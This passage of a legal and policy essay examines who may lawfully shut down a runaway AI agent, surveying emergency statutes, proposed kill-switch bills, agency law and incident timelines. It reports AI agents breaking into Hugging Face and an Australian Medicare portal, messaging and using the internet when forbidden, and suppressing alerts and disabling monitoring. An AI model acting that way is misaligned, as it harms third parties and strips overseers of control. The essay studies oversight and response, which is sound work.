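The essay also makes an objection that would hold even if the letter were lawful. It applies a test from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed the ways in which commands can fail to be law. On the essay's account, Lutnick addressed one company instead of making a general rule, kept his reasons secret, demanded something the company could not do as written, and contradicted the voluntary scheme of ten days earlier. The essay concedes that the government has on its side John Locke's argument that no legislature can foresee everything, so the executive must sometimes be free to pull down a house to stop a fire. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and did not claim that the government should lack such a power.

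### Other powers already in force

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys other US emergency statutes. Its short answer is that existing law cannot supply a licensing system for AI. The survey is still useful for a single emergency because it shows who holds each power and what must happen before it can be used.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President can regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. An American company's AI agent that escapes in an American data centre doesn't obviously qualify. The emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity has the same limit, since it concerns activity by people outside the country. The Act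 also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The President can delegate the work to a department such as the Treasury, and later Presidents can renew the emergency for decades. harmoniousdiscourse cites a Congressional Research Service count of 46 such emergencies still in force in autumn 2025.

The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to put government contracts first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for the "national defense". Presidents have delegated these powers to six agencies. Some writers have suggested that the government could use the Act to claim cloud computers in a crisis. That might push a dangerous model off the machines, but only as a side effect, and no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act is more useful to an agency that needs information. President Biden used it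 to make developers report their safety tests, in an order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The last renewal recorded in the memorandum ran until September 2025, so an agency would have to check that the power still exists before planning around it.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the most direct shutdown power, but also the least certain. It allows the President, after proclaiming a war or national emergency, to close devices that emit certain radio frequencies and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. A data centre might fall within this definition. No President has ever used the power, and according to the memorandum, courts are unlikely to extend it to AI.

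Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency statute, the King in Council can make emergency regulations. A senior minister (the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or a Treasury commissioner) can make them alone if arranging an Order in Council would cause serious delay. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, which covers money, energy, communications and health services, or to the environment or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that new rules are necessary and urgent, that existing law would be too slow or too weak, and that each measure is proportionate.

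This statute allows unusually broad delegation. The regulations can give a function to any person they name, including a power to give directions orally. A minister could therefore sign regulations overnight that allowed an agency's duty officer to order a cloud provider by telephone to disconnect a customer. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Courts can also strike them down. Ministers have never used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act.

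British ministers also have export controls. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, an article for businesses, explains that the Export Control Act 2002 covers software and technology that could include AI, but that its main purpose is to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. The Act would do little about a system causing harm inside Britain.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated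 concern. Its AI Office investigates and the Commission decides. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but the Commission can waive this in urgent cases. The EU's Court of Justice can review the decision and change the fine.

| Power | Who decides | What that person must find | How far down it can pass | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | BIS or the Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Senior BIS officials | Courts, on narrow grounds |
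| IEEPA | President | A threat largely from abroad | Departments the President chooses | Congress, and courts on the Act's limits |
| Defense Production Act | President | A need of "national defense", broadly defined | Six agencies | Courts on the Act's limits; Congress when it renews the Act |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | President | War or national emergency | Untested | Untested |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | King in Council or a senior minister | An emergency, and an urgent need for proportionate new rules | Anyone the regulations name | Parliament and the courts |
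| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the rules for models, or serious concern about a systemic risk | AI Office for investigations | EU Court of Justice |

### Powers that legislators have proposed

The AI Kill Switch Act, the American bill that followed the attack on Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown without relying on powers over exports and foreigners. Unless Congress required the Secretary to make the decision personally, the department could probably delegate this power to whichever official was on duty.

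The AI Emergency Button Act leaves shutdown controls with companies. This is the faster design because their engineers already have the controls and see problems first. But it gives officials nothing to use if the company's shutdown fails or its managers decide it would lose too much revenue.

In Britain, an MP proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI that escapes human control. The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. One remark in the debate was that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is a fair point about systems running abroad, but not about those running on servers in Britain. The bill, as introduced in November 2025, already let the Secretary of State direct regulated businesses,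 including cloud providers, when a compromise of their systems threatens national security. But a provider could dispute whether a customer's runaway agent has compromised its systems.

California's report, published in November 2026, deals most directly with the problem of speed. It recommends that a shutdown order take effect immediately while a court reviews it, and that an investigation follow every order. The company would bear the harm from a mistaken order until a judge could hear the case, and that harm could be large if nobody reviewed the order for weeks, as Anthropic's 18 days show. The investigation partly makes up for this by requiring officials to explain themselves even if the company doesn't sue.

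Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill switches, as lawmakers have framed them, leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger them, what they would turn off, and when using them would be justified. The target matters because suspending a model on its maker's servers leaves copies elsewhere running, while cutting off a data centre also disconnects customers who have nothing to do with the incident. If a statute authorized officials to "shut down the model", a duty officer would have to guess which of these Congress meant.

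Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, objects to the concentration of power. He was writing about the June directive, not the bills, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him calling it "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". He also blamed Anthropic for inviting government controls. Surrounding events give his worry some support. The Pentagon had already cut its ties with Anthropic, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the directive when it came. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. A statute with published criteria would answer part of Thierer's objection, because a company could compare its treatment with that of its rivals, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the government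 should not have such a power at all.

The government sometimes wants a model to stay on. A national security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when their access ended without warning. Anyone who drafts a shutdown power therefore has to decide whether its holder must first find out who depends on the model, and whether there is time to do so.

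The laws in force and the government bills mostly give the decision to a senior authority, such as a President, a cabinet secretary, a senior minister or the Commission. As with wiretaps, there is a good reason for this, since these measures can ruin a business or interrupt a hospital's work and voters should know whom to blame. The drawback is that the senior decision-maker may be asleep or on an aeroplane, leaving the official on duty with no power to act. Legislators could reduce this problem without moving the whole power downwards by letting the senior office-holder authorize a named post to impose a short suspension with immediate effect, and requiring the office-holder's personal decision to extend it. California's recommendations would supply the court review and the investigation, but they would also have to specify who may give the order and within how many hours a judge must hear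 the company.

### The first hour

Under export control, the official on duty in the first hour would mostly prepare a decision for somebody else. The regulations on "is informed" letters generally allow only a deputy assistant secretary, or a person acting at that official's direction, to give individual notice. They generally allow notice by telephone if a signed letter follows within two working days. So a night officer at BIS who could reach one senior colleague might pass on a lawful notice within minutes. An officer who could reach nobody would have to rely on an earlier direction that covered the case. An intent statement from the head of the agency would be a poor substitute, as it was in the American wiretap cases.

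He can do less under IEEPA and section 606(c). Unless a presidential declaration already covers the threat, he can only collect the facts the White House would need. An official in one of the six agencies with Defense Production Act powers might try to demand information from the company, if the Act is in force and his department has delegated that task to him. In Brussels, an AI Office investigator can call the company and start gathering documents, but she can't withdraw a model on her own authority. A British duty officer can ring the minister's private office and have draft regulations ready. How long that takes depends almost entirely on whether lawyers wrote the draft months before.

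An official could use the Kill Switch Act if Homeland Security had delegated its power to their post and the facts met the Act's test. Under the Emergency Button Act, the official could only phone the company and ask it to act.

In the invented case, the company's engineer has already suspended the model and the agent is still running, so an order to the company would add little. The June directive worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models and chose to obey. A licence requirement could make it unlawful to send a copy of the weights abroad, but an escaped agent could ignore the requirement. The agency's official wants the cloud provider to cut off the company's servers, which requires power over a business whose only connection with the incident is renting out the machines.

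No statute in force clearly gives an American official the power to order a computing provider to stop an AI agent. Export controls cover transfers to foreigners, and the servers may be in the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a foreign threat and a presidential declaration, and the Defense Production Act was meant to get things produced. The Kill Switch Act as reported covers orders to the AI company, so it would not help unless Congress extended it to computing providers. The official's best course is to ask the provider to act voluntarily while government lawyers seek an emergency court order, an approach Colgan and colleagues identified for electricity. A judge can order a temporary halt based on sworn evidence, and the main evidence would be an engineer's account of what the agent is doing.

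A British official has a better route, but he needs a Secretary of State to take it. If she is satisfied that the agent threatens serious damage to the country, she can make regulations that allow him to give the provider's night manager a binding order by telephone. Until she signs them, the night manager is free to refuse. An agent that has entered a few companies' systems and stolen some files may not meet the statutory test, even if it alarms the operations centre. The intent statement can help the official explain to her why the agency wants the servers off. It doesn't help her judge whether the damage is serious enough, because the two leaders who signed it wrote about an AI system that gets out of control and set no threshold of harm.

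## What laboratory staff may do without asking

The company's engineer has an easier legal problem than the agency's official, who needs a statute before he can order a business to do anything. She needs only her employer's permission to switch off its product, and a company can stop its own systems for almost any reason, subject to its contracts. If she suspends the model without permission, she may have broken company rules, but she has not used a power that legislators gave to somebody else, and no court will set the suspension aside as ultra vires.

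A laboratory employee's permission to act can come from something less than an order. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employee is an agent, and her employer is the principal.

### Authority from a stated aim

Judges made most of American agency law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, summarizes it in books called restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the basic test in § 2.01. An employee has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that her employer wants her to act that way, and her belief rests on what the employer has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, part of a free online law textbook, warns students to check both halves of the test.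 An employee may honestly hold a belief that is unreasonable, or a reasonable one that comes from somewhere other than her employer.

Section 2.02 extends authority beyond the tasks the employer names to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the employee reasonably understands those objectives when she decides what to do. In Open Casebook's example, a customer who asks a mechanic to repair her brakes need not authorize the half-inch socket or tell him which way to turn it, but she has not authorized him to open a laboratory for new braking technology. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners. The packages carried contract terms, and the court held that the homeowners were bound by them because opening the packages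 was part of the job they had given the roofers.

An intent statement fits this rule closely because it leaves the means open, and a court would judge the engineer's reading of it by what she knew that night. She is in a much stronger legal position than Sol Lindenbaum was when he approved a wiretap in the Attorney General's absence, because no legislature has restricted who may decide to suspend a company's own AI model. The company can leave that decision to anyone it likes by announcing a purpose.

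An employee can rely on the statement of intent only if she has seen it, because her authority depends on what the company has communicated to her. A statement that two leaders sign and file away gives her none. Only her chief executive's signature counts, since the head of the agency does not employ her. A court would also look at how the company had behaved before. Her belief that she had authority would be easy to defend if the company had thanked a colleague for suspending a smaller product, and hard to defend if it had reprimanded him.

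The Second Restatement, published in 1958, had a separate rule for an employee who could not practicably reach her employer and whose instructions did not cover what had happened. She could do what she reasonably believed necessary to save the employer from substantial loss. That resembles the engineer's situation that night, but the rule protected the employer's interests, so harm to strangers counted only if the employer would suffer for it. The two leaders go further in their statement by telling the engineer that the company wants the system stopped even when stopping it costs money.

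### Approval the next morning

If the engineer had no authority, her company can grant it afterwards. Section 4.01 of the Third Restatement defines ratification as the affirmance of an earlier act, which then takes effect as if it had been authorized. The chief executive could ratify the suspension in an email, or by conduct, such as telling customers that the company had suspended the model as a precaution. He has to know the important facts first, and he generally cannot ratify only part of the act.

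Companies can therefore ratify a decision after the fact, which the British government could not do in the Adams case. But the engineer cannot count on this, because her chief executive has no obligation to approve what she did and may refuse if the alarm was false and the company lost a day of revenue. Ratification also does little to protect her if the company gives it only when the alarm turns out to be real.

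A company that authorizes an act, whether before or after it happens, is responsible for the consequences. Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets people act through others while ensuring that they do not escape the consequences of their choices. If the company authorized the suspension, a hospital that lost a service it had paid for would bring its complaint to the company. Whether the hospital had a good claim would depend on the contract, particularly on whether it allowed the company to suspend service for security reasons.

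### Outsiders, confidences and prohibitions

The company can give the engineer only the authority it has. It cannot authorize her to enter another firm's network to pursue the agent, even if that would serve the agreed purpose, or to disclose secrets it has promised a customer to keep.

The engineer can still ask the cloud provider to disconnect the rented servers, because the company is the provider's customer. The provider's night manager will want to know whether the engineer speaks for the company. Under the rule of apparent authority in § 2.03, the provider can hold the company to the request if the night manager reasonably believes that the engineer has authority, and if something the company did led her to believe it. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) stresses the second condition. The engineer's own assurance over the telephone is therefore not enough, but a list of authorized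 contacts on the company's account is. If the company has put its duty engineers on that list, the provider can disconnect the servers at once, and the agency's official may never need the order that he probably has no power to give. If only the head of infrastructure is on the list, the night manager would be right to refuse.

Express prohibitions cause more trouble. Suppose a company policy allows only the head of infrastructure to order a suspension that affects all customers. Any other employee must obey lawful instructions, and she can hardly claim to believe that her employer wants what its policy forbids. She could argue that the chief executive signed the intent statement later and outranks whoever wrote the policy. That is a respectable argument, but she would have to make it to the people who wrote the policy. The leaders could have avoided this dispute with one sentence stating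 which document takes precedence at night.

### Dismissal, secrets and Senate Bill 53

Even an employee who acted within her authority can lose her job. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. California's courts forbid dismissals that offend basic public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to commit a crime. That rule probably would not protect someone fired for suspending a model too hastily.

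Disclosure may also breach the duty of confidence that employees owe their employers, which AI companies usually reinforce by contract, and facts about an unreleased model may be trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer mainly wants help with containment, so she would need to be able to say that she also suspected a crime, which is plausible when software is entering other people's computers. The exception refers to American officials, so it offers little protection to someone who rings a ministry in London or Canberra.

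The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gives stronger protection to fewer people. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish a covered employee for raising concerns with the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her own superior, or a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate, or use a contract to stop her from doing so.

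To be protected by the Act, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An AI agent that evades its developer's control can cause such an incident, but one that has entered a few companies' systems may fall far short of the threshold. An employee who doesn't meet the Act's test can turn to California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of other laws.

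If the company retaliates, the employee need only show that her protected disclosure was a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

None of this protects an employee for stopping a system. SB 53 would protect the engineer if she told the Attorney General that a dangerous model was running and left it running, but not if she suspended it and told nobody.

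Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly requires actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it usually won't cover an agent that reads files on a government website. The 24-hour limit also gives a company time to reach its chief executive, even at night, and does not authorise an engineer to call the authorities herself.

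### Who may pause a model

SB 53 requires the largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it need not say who may switch a model off. If a company does include such a rule, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and a covered employee who reports a violation is protected. The rule would therefore be more useful to the engineer in the framework than in an intent statement.

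OpenAI's standing arrangements mainly cover decisions that people can schedule. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes safety review before a model moves to the next stage, with roles for an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. In August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the main document behind those reviews, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

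OpenAI's monitoring system now pages on-call researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that this rule covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. For the more powerful Astra, it covers every run in which the model uses tools.

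This rule is close to what the engineer needs. It makes uncertainty a reason to pause, whatever the responder's rank, and the company has accepted the resulting delay in advance. Some older industries have given workers a similar right to stop a job. However, OpenAI designed the rule for research and testing inside the company, where a mistaken pause delays a project, and its description does not extend the rule to suspending a released product for every customer. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but its account of the incident does not name those people.

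The 2025 editions of the two other leading frameworks were less specific about the first half hour. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and committed the company to internal emergency procedures, such as those for pausing training and restricting access to a released model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval of a response plan to corporate governance bodies. Neither framework gave an engineer on shift the power to act first, though both companies may have had internal rules that did.

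### Hugging Face: May to August 2026

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account, and the exchanges with Hugging Face on 16 and 20 July come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

| Date | Decision | Who could have acted sooner, and what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet when it should have done neither. The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what this meant | The team that saw it, which had no clear rule on when to escalate or who could stop a run |
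| 5 July | After an outage, security staff opened an incident and began repairs | The security staff, who had the authority to act but did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May |
| About 8 July | OpenAI resumed the security tests | Whoever approved the restart. OpenAI later promised a clearer rule on who must do so |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI | The staff running the tests, if anyone had asked them to check their own agents |
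| 19 July | A security alert led staff to start stopping the test runs | Anyone on call, if OpenAI had monitored the tests more closely |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and made the connection public | The same investigators, if they had started on 16 July |
| August | Leaders announced a two-week pause in some training and the 30-minute rule | Leaders, who needed nobody's permission |

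The intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it for about ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. For most of that time, OpenAI staff had no reason to look for a problem, so they were not waiting for approval to act. When the alert arrived on 19 July, they began stopping runs the same day. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, and it had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, but the estimate suggests that the 30-minute rule would have been useless in July without an alert to start the 30 minutes.

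Late May is different because somebody did see something. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It has not published whether the team thought it could stop the run, asked to and was refused, or did not think the behaviour serious. This matters because an intent statement would help a team that wanted to act but did not dare, but not a team that saw no emergency.

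Outside investigators have not filled that gap. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period starts after the May observation and the 5 July repairs and ends before OpenAI's response began.

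The decisions in August were slower and larger. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed them to the July attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI says that tightening its research systems caused significant cost and delay. Senior people can deliberate before accepting a commercial loss of that size, but the engineer on shift has to know beforehand that they would accept it.

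### Medicare: June to October 2026

In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates come mainly from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a chronology in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, *Information Age*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

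The access happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team found it during a retrospective review and had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, early in September, but that the government received no formal notice until about a week later. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its public inbox for security tips.

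Anyone on the security team could physically have sent that email in August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained further to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Nobody had told them that a foreign government should be informed at once, or who at OpenAI should call it. American whistleblower law would not have given much protection to an employee who told the government sooner, because SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the recipients, and aggregate statistics fall far short of a catastrophic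 risk.

The Australian side then also lost time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and found the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its security staff started validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. At 6 p.m. that day, after executives discussed the effect and agreed, the agency took the portal offline. The operations centre worked round the clock, but it seems to have waited for confirmation and for executives before closing a website that publishes statistics. A standing permission to close a low-value site for a day while staff checked a credible report could have saved most of that time.

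News of the breach was also slow to reach senior levels of government. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and the minister's advisers learned of it on 17 September. The offices of the Prime Minister and Deputy Prime Minister, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. The rating was defensible as a measure of how much data the agent had read, but it was a poor guide to whether ministers would want to know that an AI system had broken into a government website by itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York a few days later and complained that there had been no notification until 10 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

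At the October hearing Kwon apologized. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. OpenAI had since alerted the state government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The new practice is a kind of intent statement, since OpenAI has decided in advance that speed matters more than a complete account. But the committee heard about it from Kwon, a senior executive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that Altman had declined to appear, and the staff who handled the report in August and September did not explain their choices in public.

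### New rules and a lawsuit

Six days after the hearing, the committee sent Albanese early recommendations, including independent safety audits and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review. HeadTopics reports that these include a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting by a deadline, and work on possible criminal penalties, including for failing to prevent serious harm by a model. HeadTopics also reports that the breach broke no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

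The committee's final report then made 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes one that would stop regulators from penalizing a company based on information it is required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity, though they could still investigate independently. A company would then have less reason to delay calling until it had finished its own investigation. The protection would do little for an employee who called without permission, because the threat to her comes from her employer.

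California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", given the environment in which OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. The complaint also mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during tests, though these reports do not amount to 80 attacks.

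OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not ruled. The suit concerns how OpenAI set up and supervised its tests, and its named defendants are two OpenAI entities, so it does not currently threaten an engineer who pauses a run or fails to. One allegation is still relevant to engineers. Bonta pointed out that OpenAI reported in October that some agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a responder cannot use a 30-minute rule if she is never paged.

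### The engineer's two decisions

The engineer probably has the authority to suspend the model for all customers, provided she has read the intent statement and no policy reserves the decision for someone else. The company's stated objective is to stop the system from spreading, and suspension is an ordinary way to do that. She needs only a reasonable belief that control has been lost, even if it turns out to be wrong. She has good grounds for that belief if an agent is acting on other organizations' computers and may exist in an unknown number of copies.

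The weak point in her case is that she cut off everyone. If she could have stopped only the account or test the agent came from, a sceptical manager would ask why she didn't. She would answer that she did not know how many copies were running. That answer would be stronger if she had written it down at the time, tried the narrower step first where that took only minutes, and kept calling her superiors so that they could reverse her decision. The company could spare her most of this argument by extending something like OpenAI's 30-minute rule to released products and requiring a senior person to confirm the suspension within a few hours.

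Her authority under § 2.02 to give the agency confidential facts is harder to establish. She can argue that telling the agency was incidental to the agreed purpose because containment needed its help, and the agency's signature on the same statement makes her belief more reasonable. But the two leaders promised to accept commercial loss and promised nothing about information. Her authority is therefore strongest for the company's own facts that the agency needs that night, such as which systems the agent has entered, when it started and what she has already tried. It is weakest for customers' names and data, which the company may have no right to share.

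The other protections also fail to cover a disclosure made simply because the agency would be useful. If the agency is federal and incident response is part of her job, SB 53 covers her, but only if she reasonably believes that the danger is on the scale the Act requires or that the company has broken its rules. The trade-secret exception covers her if she is reporting a suspected crime in confidence. The organizations whose systems the agent has entered also need to know. Telling them about an intrusion into their own computers discloses few secrets, but the company still decides whether to call them. Kwon's new policy would make that decision for her. Without such a policy, she would do best to tell the agency only that an incident is under way and which computers are affected, and ask the company's lawyer in the morning whether she may say more.

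## Safety rules that let staff depart from the rules

The company's engineer has to infer her authority from a signed purpose, general agency law and whatever her employer's policies leave open. People who run nuclear reactors, aircraft, ships and offshore oil platforms can instead point to a regulation that lets them depart from the rules. Regulators in those industries accept that rules written in advance will sometimes be wrong for the situation, and that the person at the controls may have no time to ask for an exception.

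### Nuclear operators and their licences

An American nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set limits on pressures, temperatures and equipment and list the steps operators must take if a system fails. Until the 1980s, federal rules never let a plant depart from them. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators needed to close off the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to force water into the reactor, before the nitrogen entered the core. Nobody had foreseen this need when the plant was licensed, and its specifications prohibited closing off the tanks.

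The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) used that example when it proposed changing the rules, and observed that plants were "understandably reluctant" to act against their licences. The result was 10 CFR 50.54(x). The current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) permits "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification" in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent way to give adequate or equivalent protection within the licence. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand.

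One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, had argued for giving the decision to senior operators because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the specifications. Someone who doesn't know why a limit exists cannot judge well when to break it. The senior operator is the lowest rank that may decide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explained that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and that those staff need no operator's licence. A senior operator on the night shift can therefore act alone when no one more senior is available.

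The Commission also kept its own staff out of the decision. A review group had recommended that the most senior Commission employee available should concur before a plant departed from its licence. The Commission refused because this approval would amount to amending the licence by the wrong procedure and would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. Its staff on site might also be unqualified to judge. According to the eCFR, the plant must notify the Commission within an hour of departing from its technical specifications, and the Commission reviews the decision afterwards. In 1982 the Commission promised to take enforcement action only if the plant had acted unreasonably in all the circumstances. It conceded in its proposal that it was offering little guidance on which situations would qualify and no standards for the later review. It still thought the permission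 worth having, and used almost the same words in an optional licensing framework for commercial plants that it published in March 2026.

### Pilots, ships' masters and offshore crews

The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot needs no approval to deviate from the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask for a written report. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

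Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), as quoted on the private site shipinspection.eu, the owner, the charterer or anyone else "shall not prevent or restrict the master", the captain of a merchant ship, from taking a decision that the master professionally judges necessary for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. The rule is meant to stop commercial pressure from overriding the master's judgement, and it doesn't lift any safety requirement. IGPI's *Guidance notes for videos*, from an international group of ship insurers, acknowledge that some masters hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions, and urge managers to assure them of support. One seafarer gave an example of why in a complaint to CHIRP, a charity that collects confidential safety reports, describing charter contracts that require ships to berth on the starboard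 side whatever the wind and tide, and allow the charterer to have a master removed for not complying.

Offshore oil and gas workers have the widest permission, because it covers everyone on the job. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) added it to the American rules three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Under 30 CFR 250.1930, operators must give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when there is imminent risk or danger. The eCFR's definition of such danger covers conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a stop notice must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly way. Only the person with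 "ultimate work authority" on the platform may allow it to resume, and someone must record that decision in writing.

| Rule | Who may act | On what evidence | What they may override | Who must be told, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
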